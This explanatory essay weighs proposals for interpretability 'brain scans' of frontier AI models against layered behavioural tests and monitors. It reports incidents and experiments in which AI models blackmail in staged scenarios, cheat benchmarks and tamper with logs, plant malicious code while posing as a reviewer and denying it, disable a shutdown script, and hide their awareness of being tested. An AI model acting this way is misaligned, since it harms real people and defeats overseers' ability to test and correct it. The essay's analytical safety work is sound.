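# "Brain scans" for frontier AI models: the goal of an MRI-style checkup and the five-to-ten-year estimate

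## What a brain scan of an AI model would be, and where the five-to-ten-year estimate comes from

A "brain scan" of an AI model is a proposed test that would examine the model's internal workings and report its faults. The phrase comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published on 24 April 2025 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model does by studying its internal workings. Amodei argued that the field had come far enough to make a brain scan a realistic goal, and he bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years.

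The test would fill a gap in developers' understanding of language models that doesn't exist for ordinary software. A delivery app lets a customer add a tip because somebody wrote the code for tipping. A language model's abilities come instead from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model produces good text. The resulting system works, but its developers have little idea why it picks one word over another.

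Amodei wanted a checkup of a whole state-of-the-art model with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues". He listed tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to do what its developers have trained it to refuse), and the cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole. A tool could be good at finding one of these and useless for another, since a jailbreak weakness concerns how the model responds to hostile input, while a tendency to deceive is closer to a character trait. Amodei did not rank the items or say how many faulty models the scan should catch, or how many sound ones it could wrongly flag and still be useful.

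Amodei compared its use to a doctor ordering an MRI, prescribing a drug and ordering another MRI to see whether the drug is working. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again. In a footnote, he cautioned that they should avoid training a model directly on the scan's readings or consulting the scan too often during one training run, because either could produce a model that looks sound on the scan but isn't. He thought it likely that formal versions of such tests would become a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable models.

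### One forecast, one goal and one fear

The essay contains three statements about time, and they concern different things.

The five-to-ten-year figure is a forecast about the whole field. Amodei thought interpretability could realistically become an "MRI for AI", a dependable means of finding out what is wrong with a model, and he expected it to work on "even very advanced AI". He would "bet strongly" that the field, "on its current trajectory", would get there within 5–10 years, or between April 2030 and April 2035 counting from the essay. He attached no probability to the bet. Including "even very advanced AI" makes the bet harder to win, because the scan has to work on the models of the 2030s, which will be far more capable than the models that existed when Amodei wrote.

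Anthropic's own goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei did not define a "problem" or say what would count as reliable detection, and "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The goal fits the five-to-ten-year forecast most naturally as an easier milestone along the way, detecting most problems in the models of the day. But Amodei did not explain how the goal differs from a brain scan, and a tool that reliably detected most problems in a model would already do much of what a brain scan is meant to do.

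Amodei feared that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he again gave the full definition: a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote that it could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In June he thought it likely if the established trends in AI progress held for another year or two. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and asked for a slower pace so that safety work could keep up.

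Press coverage merged these statements. ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* said in its headline that Amodei aimed to understand AI models by 2027, which gives the scan the wrong date. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, kept the dates separate in the article's body but wrote that the scans "could take five to 10 years". This wording leaves out the condition and turns a strong bet on success into an estimate of how long the work might take.

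On these dates, very powerful AI would arrive years before the scan. If the AI arrives at the end of 2027 and the scan at the earliest point in its forecast, the gap is more than two years. At the other extreme, it is over nine years. Amodei acknowledged this and called the situation a race. He proposed, among other remedies, restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which he thought could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability research. On his own dates, a lead of that size would not close even the shorter gap, so the research would also have to speed up. He added that the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance makes it possible to find somewhat more of a model's problems.

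The condition "on its current trajectory" is based on a short run of results. On 27 March 2025, four weeks before the essay, Anthropic announced that its researchers could follow some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Kahn (2025) reported this work for Fortune in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*. Anthropic had also run an exercise where one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several others tried to work out what it was. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei gave these two lines of work as his main reasons for optimism, and noted that a year earlier nobody could trace a model's steps or pick out millions of concepts inside it.

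He also acknowledged that much was missing. Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but believed that even a small model might hold a billion or more. By those figures, the researchers had found about 3 percent at best. They had also traced by hand only a small number of the pathways that connect concepts, and expected there to be millions.

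Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically put most of its effort into fully understanding models by taking them apart into readable components. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A scan could still come out of that work, but a forecast that extrapolates from a line of research is somewhat less reliable when the people who led the research move much of their effort elsewhere.

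### What there is to scan

A question from Amodei's essay makes a convenient example: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A capable model answers "Austin".

The model is a very long list of numbers, called its *weights*. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same for every question. To answer the Dallas question, the model converts each piece of the text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, combining them with the weights at every step. The intermediate results are called *activations*. A question about baking bread would go through the same weights but produce different activations.

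A *neuron* is a small unit within this arithmetic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes what one does in a language model. The neuron computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to a running total that the layers pass along. In symbols, neuron *i* contributes *a*ᵢ(*x*) × **v**ᵢ on input *x*. The activation *a*ᵢ(*x*) depends on the input, while the list **v**ᵢ is part of the weights and never changes after training. Suppose a neuron's list pushes the model towards words to do with Texas. Its activation might be 4 on the Dallas question and 0 on the question about bread, but the direction in which it can push is the same in both cases.

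A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. It can involve one neuron or a combination of many. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them, so researchers train separate tools called sparse autoencoders to find the combinations. In the Dallas case, Anthropic's researchers found that a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and that "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so someone who saw only the text could guess this middle step but not observe it.

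Researchers can also test whether a pattern like this affects the model's output. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes an experiment in which a model was asked how many legs an animal has. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The simplest instrument for reading activations is the *linear probe*, a classifier that looks for one chosen property. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary model with three neurons. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats, records the three activations each time and averages them, getting, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Treated as an arrow in three-dimensional space, this average is the "cat direction". The researcher then compares new activations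 with it by taking the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The probe classifies activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3], which score 0.99, as cat-related, and activations of [0.1, 0.9, 0.1], which score 0.14, as unrelated. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and researchers usually fit the direction to examples both with and without the property, but the principle is the same.

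A probe for lying works like the probe for cats, but is built from examples of lying. Either probe may miss whatever its examples leave out. If the researcher only collected texts about cats as pets, for instance, the probe may miss cats in biology or cats as a metaphor. According to Astral Codex Ten, this problem is likely to be worse for subjects such as ethical reasoning, where a model may well hold several related concepts in different places.

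### A state on one input and a standing tendency

The Dallas example describes only the model's *state*, meaning what its activations contained while it processed one particular input. The items at the top of Amodei's list, such as a tendency to deceive, concern what the model would do across a range of situations, including ones nobody has tried. A model that deceives people only when it judges that it is unobserved has a tendency to deceive, but it could be honest in any number of observed conversations.

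Going from the first kind of fact to the second requires a long inference because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ different inputs of just twenty pieces. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to check one at a time.

An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how the inference can fail even when the reading is right. Anthropic's researchers used a method that picks out internal patterns tied to particular words. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that such a pattern can be active without the model writing the word. According to The Decoder, the researchers applied the method to a staged scenario in which the model reads emails and has an opportunity to blackmail a supervisor. The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything, so it had internally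 marked the situation as invented. When the researchers disabled those patterns and reran the scenario, the model attempted blackmail in some runs.

The original run alone gave an accurate reading and showed good behaviour, but it did not justify concluding that Sonnet 4.5 does not blackmail people, because the model's restraint depended partly on its taking the scenario for a test. The altered runs cannot show how often the unaltered model would resort to blackmail in a situation it took to be real, because disabling patterns changes the model. Readings can also make a model look worse than it is. For example, a probe for deception may respond strongly while a model writes a con man's lines in a play, which is not evidence that the model is dishonest.

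The medical comparison tends to obscure this difficulty. An ordinary MRI shows anatomy, which changes little from one day to the next, while most interpretability tools are closer to a recording of brain activity during a single task. A model's weights are the counterpart of anatomy, so some researchers look for tendencies there. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in models that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original version, and used the differences to find behaviours that the extra training had introduced. Those differences are evidence about something lasting in the model, but finding them required the original version. If a tendency developed during a model's main training, investigators would have no equally capable copy without that tendency to compare it with.

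Amodei wrote in April 2025 that experiments had shown models lying when researchers guided their training in somewhat artificial ways, but that there was no evidence of "a general tendency or general intent" to deceive for the sake of power. He thought seeing inside models could help a lot in finding out whether they have such a tendency. Worse behavior has been reported since. Lindsey mentions Claude and other systems carrying out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. But these are individual episodes, and a *whole-model scan* would have to show whether a given model has a lasting disposition behind them.

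Researchers disagree about whether to aim for such a scan. Amodei thinks it is achievable and that the most capable models will need it. Nanda (2025), writing for a Google DeepMind team in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says the team has given up on completely reverse-engineering models and favours partial methods that researchers can test on today's models against concrete safety goals. Researchers also disagree about how far off complete understanding is. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are already understandable in models of up to trillions of parameters. Astral Codex Ten, however, reports that methods that had worked on very small models failed on real ones, and that different teams mapping the same model produced different maps.

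## The case for scanning models before they are released

Developers train a model's behaviour instead of programming it. Amodei argues that a model, unlike ordinary software, could therefore develop an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power without anybody intending it.

Suppose training has produced a deceptive model. When its developer tests it before release, the model has a reason to behave well, since a bad result could lead to retraining or a cancelled launch. If it is capable enough to notice the test and understand the stakes, it will act as an honest model would, so the developer can't tell from its behaviour whether it is deceptive. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He concedes that the answer may be informative, but thinks it is obviously unreliable because the questioner is trying to detect deceit.

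So the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behavior, and supporters of scanning expect to find it in the weights and activations. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, similarly argued in May that without access to models' internals, governments and independent testers may soon struggle to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control.

This step assumes that a model can disguise its words more easily than its internals. Amodei thinks so because training may reward a model for appearing sound, but won't reward it for looking sound on a scan unless developers train on the scan's readings.

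The argument holds even if the model recognises only some of its tests. Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 situations it takes to be real, and never in one it takes for a test. Its developer runs 1,000 test cases. If the model takes them all to be real, the chance that it never misbehaves is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the developer will almost certainly catch the fault. If the model recognises 96 percent of the cases as tests, only 40 can expose the fault, and the chance that it never misbehaves rises to 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent. The developer would need 25 times as many cases to restore the original odds.

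Amodei also makes an argument for scanning that applies even if models aren't deceptive. Developers can only discover a jailbreak by finding the words that trigger it, and the number of possible tricks is huge. He thinks that if developers could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

### Scan, treat and scan again

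Suppose a test shows that a model exploits loopholes in its tasks, and the developers retrain it until it stops. They may have removed the tendency, or they may have taught the model to exploit loopholes only where nobody checks. Running the same test again won't show which happened.

The repeat scan in Amodei's MRI-style cycle is meant to show whether the treatment worked. It can do so only if it is independent of the treatment, so he wanted developers to guard the scan results as they would a hidden test set. He had in mind the most capable models, such as those in the fourth tier of Anthropic's safety policy.

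He did not want governments to require scans yet, because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. He suggested that governments instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

### Whether models notice tests, and what they do then

A deceptive model has to recognise its tests to pass them by behaving well. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and the evidence for it is now strong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended.

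A comparison by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI suggests that models can tell tests from real use fairly well. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that they compared six models' written reasoning in a test of whether a model respects warnings with the reasoning in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, but one that raised the suspicion equally often in both settings would not be telling them apart.

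It's less clear that models behave better once they notice they're being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. The blackmail experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests the same.

AISI ran into the same problem in a test described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. They started the tested model off with a summary of earlier failed attempts, used another model to simulate the environment, and counted how often the tested model tried to get malicious code to an outsider unconnected to the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, while three later Claude models did so in 1 percent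 or fewer.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether this large apparent improvement in alignment meant that the newer models were safer or just better at recognising this kind of test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the later models did so far more often.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent. If it thought no real people could be hurt, it may have been more willing to attack than on the real internet. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's report on the model, allows for this explanation but still treats the behaviour as concerning, because the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either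 way.

Hsu and Arnesen's results fit the simple version of the argument least well. All six models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. Success seemed to depend heavily on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about heeding warnings, but only 22.8 percent when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

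Current models seem to try to do what they think the examiner wants, and they sometimes guess wrong, so they don't always behave well when they notice a test. This complicates the premise, but the conclusion mostly holds, because a score that depends on the model's guess about the examiner is a poor guide to what the model will do without one. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank them.

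Developers could do more to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 documents this awareness but gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, it changes the model's behaviour.

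### What chains of thought still reveal

Most of these figures come from the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. If models reliably wrote down their deceitful plans, developers could read them and would need a scan much less.

Chains of thought are useful. In AISI's hacking test, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 delivered an attack. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests that it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Their actions alone would not have shown this difference. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that a chain of thought can be valuable without being a faithful account of the model's computation, as long as it helps a monitor predict things such as whether the model will cause harm.

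This source of information may be disappearing. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), AISI researchers interviewed 25 experts from companies, government, academia and non-profits. They concluded in May that the chain of thought is currently the most informative signal for monitoring but is under significant pressure. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

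A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Anthropic likewise wrote that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words.

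A model may also write out its reasoning at length and still mislead the reader. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation, because they kept writing this in their chains of thought. In September, Anthropic took back this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. Anthropic also tried out new monitors that read chains of thought for signs of sabotage and recklessness, but they missed the most serious case. The monitor, too, accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and that nobody could get hurt.

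OpenAI has been more positive about chains of thought in the documents cited here. It reports that models get better at spotting artificial tests as they become more capable, and that monitors may miss misbehaviour, but neither finding shows that the reasoning itself has become less informative. The evidence for a decline comes mainly from AISI and Anthropic.

### The break-ins of 2026

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world settings. He thought this lack of evidence was why the debate about these risks had become so polarised, since it relied on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others found laughable. He sympathised with both sides.

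He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence, because it might show a deceitful or power-hungry thought as a model was having it. He doubted that companies would slow down to address the risk with so much money at stake, but thought truly compelling evidence could make a slowdown barely possible.

New evidence came in the summer of 2026, mostly from records of what models had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used the board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, and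 they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

Anthropic's incidents also took place in hacking exercises. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed.

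AISI had its own incident in late July, after it deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the worst run. The model offered a software developer a bug fix containing hidden malicious code, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for it. When another user called the code malicious, the model denied wrongdoing and replaced it with a new malicious version while claiming to have corrected a mistake. The developer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

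In these incidents, dangerous behaviour emerged in several models from more than one company, though none of the companies had set out to train it in. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he saw no evidence of such behaviour "emerging in a more naturalistic way", and that part of his account is now out of date. However, the models were doing hacking exercises, often with safeguards off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

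Amodei also said there was no evidence of a general intent to deceive for the sake of power, and there is none in these incidents. Mythos 5 deceived people, but it did so to complete the exercise. Anthropic assessed four of the incidents, not including AISI's, and found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, but this was part of an effort to get cheats past the scoring system.

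Calling the break-ins honest mistakes would be too generous. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work it was relying on, indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all 16 included, the model continued the attack in every run, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

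Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated, such as the presence of a file that many programmers keep for their AI assistants, and its clearly bad reasons all favoured carrying on. The researchers think the underlying motive was probably to finish the task, but this is hard to establish. Their evidence is mostly what the model wrote and how it answered questions, so they would have trouble spotting a different motive that the model never expressed. An instrument that could read motives directly would be very useful here, which is probably the strongest support the incidents give to the case for scanning.

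In another respect, they count against the case for scanning. That case is about models that behave well in tests, and Mythos 5 behaved badly in them. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, but Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Once researchers built such exercises, the behaviour appeared repeatedly, so better behavioural tests could have caught it.

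So far, ordinary records have provided some of the persuasive evidence of misalignment that Amodei expected from interpretability. When Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", it cited the incidents as the reason. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues count chains of thought among the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers to act. Interpretability could still produce something more decisive, especially about a model that hides its intentions well.

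### Whether better tests and monitoring would be enough

If tests can catch a fault like Mythos 5's, developers might do better to improve their tests than to wait for a scan. OpenAI's approach shows how much developers can improve their tests. The company accepts that nobody can test a model in every possible situation and combines three sources of evidence.

It runs fixed sets of test cases for known problems. It also watches models during training and in real work. It has them continue from points in real, anonymised conversations, which gives them fewer clues that they are in a test. It also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour, and the auditors change the task each time in response to what the model does. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records without telling the user.

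Developers can also block harmful actions as they happen. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its break-ins, and it believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If good monitors and secure environments can stop a model from acting on a hidden tendency to deceive, the developer doesn't need to know whether the model has one.

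Supporters of scanning reply that each of these methods is weakest against the model they worry about most, one that behaves well until it has an opportunity that matters. OpenAI acknowledges much of this. A test that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Replaying real conversations helps, but a simulated tool that returns something inconsistent can reveal that the model is being tested. Monitoring real use avoids this problem, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and some would be too serious to wait for. The first sign of trouble from such a model could be a disaster, which is the main reason for wanting to scan it before release.

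The AI auditors are the strongest part of the objection because they can look for situations that no human thought to test. But they judge a model by the behaviour they observe, so a model that recognises the auditor can adjust its behaviour. They can make it harder for a deceptive model to pass, but a clean result doesn't show whether the model is sound or was just careful.

This is a good argument for wanting evidence from inside the model, but it doesn't show that anyone can get evidence reliable enough to decide a release. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues say that methods for examining a model's internals are a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for what developers stand to lose elsewhere. Companies have started to use simple tools such as linear probes in some products, while more advanced methods remain experimental.

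## The case for many partial checks instead of one reliable scan

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to hope for something close to what Amodei describes. When he entered the field in the early 2020s, it seemed possible to learn what every neuron in a model does and how the neurons fit together. By 2025 he had concluded that this ambition hadn't worked out very well. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being "an incredibly big deal" and now saw a high chance of it being "a medium big deal".

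Nanda still thinks developers should look inside models. But he wants them to treat what they find as one imperfect source of evidence among several, rather than count on a single test to show that a model is safe.

### Why Nanda does not expect a reliable scan

Nanda set out his doubts in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), an essay he wrote shortly after Amodei's. He agrees with Amodei that a model's words seem much easier to fake than its internals, but he objects that supporters of interpretability hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than their own tools. A researcher looking inside a model can also miss deception, even if the model does nothing to hide it.

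He originally framed the essay as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. On a closer reading, he found that Amodei hadn't explicitly claimed this, and he corrected the framing. They still disagree about whether interpretability can become reliable.

An example from the interview shows why Nanda is pessimistic. A model asked which sport Michael Jordan plays looks up the fact and answers "basketball". It probably also gets a small push towards "basketball" from the word "Jordan", another from basketball being a common sport, and another towards answering in English because the question is in English. A full explanation would have to include all these rules of thumb. Nanda compares this to understanding a person well enough to say that he is talking 1 percent faster because he slept half an hour less than usual.

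Researchers can ignore such details for most purposes, but not when trying to prove that a model has no tendency to deceive. Even if they have explained 99 percent of the model, the deception could be in the other 1 percent. One commenter on the essay suggested running only the part of the model that researchers understand, which would exclude any deception in the rest. Others replied that existing explanations covered perhaps 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts they were about, and that pieces which make sense individually might still do something unexpected together.

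Nanda replied similarly in October 2026, after Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda worried that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The example is deliberately silly, but researchers could indeed know what each neuron usually does without knowing what every combination can do.

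He is less sure of his forecast than the essay's title suggests. He calls it "a very strong statement" to say that human researchers will never make interpretability truly reliable, and he allows for a major change in how developers train models or how researchers study them. He also says he can't predict what would happen if huge numbers of AI systems worked on the problem, which he thinks could well happen before superintelligence. AI-run research is a large exception to a forecast about the 2030s. Cammarata already used AI tools to interpret his neurons.

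Nanda doesn't think any other method will do better either. He compares guaranteeing that a neural network isn't deceptive to guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you.

### How much a second check helps

If no check is reliable, developers can use several. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same faults.

Suppose a developer has 100 faulty models and two checks, each of which misses 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the second check also misses 20 percent of the 20 models that got past the first, so only 4 escape both. If the second check fails on exactly the same models as the first, all 20 escape and the developer has gained nothing. In general:

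P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last term matters most. If the second check misses half of the faults that got past the first, 10 percent escape both. If it is especially good at catching the faults the first misses, fewer than 4 percent escape both, and possibly none do.

A fairly poor second check can be more useful than a good one if its errors overlap less with those of the first. If the first check misses 20 percent of faults, adding a second that misses 40 percent, independently of the first, reduces the share missed by both to 8 percent. Adding one that misses only 10 percent, all of which the first also misses, reduces it to 10 percent. Nanda's argument for including interpretability relies on this effect. He describes interpretability as a source of "de-correlated signal", meaning that it should fail in different cases from behavioural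 tests.

The same arithmetic shows why he doesn't expect many checks together to be highly reliable. He suggests, loosely, that high reliability might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Five independent checks that each miss 20 percent of faulty models would meet that standard, since together they would miss 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. But suppose 10 percent of faulty models have a fault that none of the checks can detect, and each check independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each check still misses 20 percent overall, but two together miss about 11 percent, and adding more can't bring that below 10 percent.

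A developer who measured each check separately would get the same 20 percent in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to run all the checks on the same faulty models and count how many pass every check. This requires models with known faults, but researchers have trouble establishing when a model is really being deceptive.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5 percent of sound models and the developer investigates every flag, then with five independent checks the developer will investigate about 23 percent of sound models.

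#### Checks that fail differently, and checks that fail together

Nanda described an experiment in which two safeguards seemed to fail in different places. His team gave a model harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks and used probes to look for signs that the model recognised the harm. The model often complied, but its activations still represented the request as harmful. The jailbreak had stopped that recognition from leading to a refusal. A probe that detected the recognition could therefore catch requests that the model failed to refuse.

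When his interviewer mentioned a detection rate of 99.9 percent, Nanda said the figure was technically true but would impress people more than it should. The probes detected harmful requests, which is easier than detecting harmful intentions in the model, and attackers hadn't yet had much chance to try to beat them. An attacker who knows about both safeguards will look for a jailbreak that defeats both, and the safeguards' errors may then stop being independent.

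Safeguards can also fail together from the start. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a security simulation in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of another, GPT-6 Astra. The checking model missed 19 percent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records compared.

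One plausible explanation is that the other model's excuses convinced the monitor, just as Anthropic's monitor accepted the excuse that Mythos 5's targets were simulated. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. At one point OpenAI asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process full chains of thought, a restriction that AISI says made its evaluations less effective.

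A check on activations might avoid this weakness because it doesn't rely on the model writing truthfully. But it isn't automatically independent of checks that read the chain of thought. If researchers find their examples of deception by reading chains of thought and train a probe on them, the probe may miss the same kinds of deception they missed.

### Google DeepMind's working method

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team now chooses its research. They wrote that they were disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including their own work on sparse autoencoders. They want research to pay off within about ten years, and they especially value work that would pay off in two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives that soon.

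Their method starts with a safety problem that will matter for advanced AI and already appears in some form today, such as models behaving differently when they notice a test. The researchers then define a *proxy task*, a stand-in they can measure on an existing model. For example, they might take a model that behaves better in tests than elsewhere and try to remove that difference. They ask whether success would make them more confident about solving the larger problem, and choose a different task if it wouldn't.

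Next, they try the simplest methods that might work, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe or *steering*. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. They develop something more complicated only if these methods fail, and keep it only if it does better than they did on the same task.

The main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found misaligned behaviour in 0 percent of cases, but largely because the model recognised the tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. The pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field years of effort, did no better.

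This result didn't require a full explanation of how Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests. However, as in the blackmail experiment, altering the model could have distorted the result. If the pattern also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the misalignment. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they say researchers need to check for it.

In another case, the team investigated a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought and changing its instructions, without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer after being told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the chain of thought suggested that the model was confused about whether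 finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

The researchers stopped there because they had answered their question. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case. The investigation also depended on an informative chain of thought, which developers may not be able to rely on for much longer.

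A complicated technique can still be the best choice under this method. In one project the team supervised, researchers wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the examples. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the unwanted concept's activations during training.

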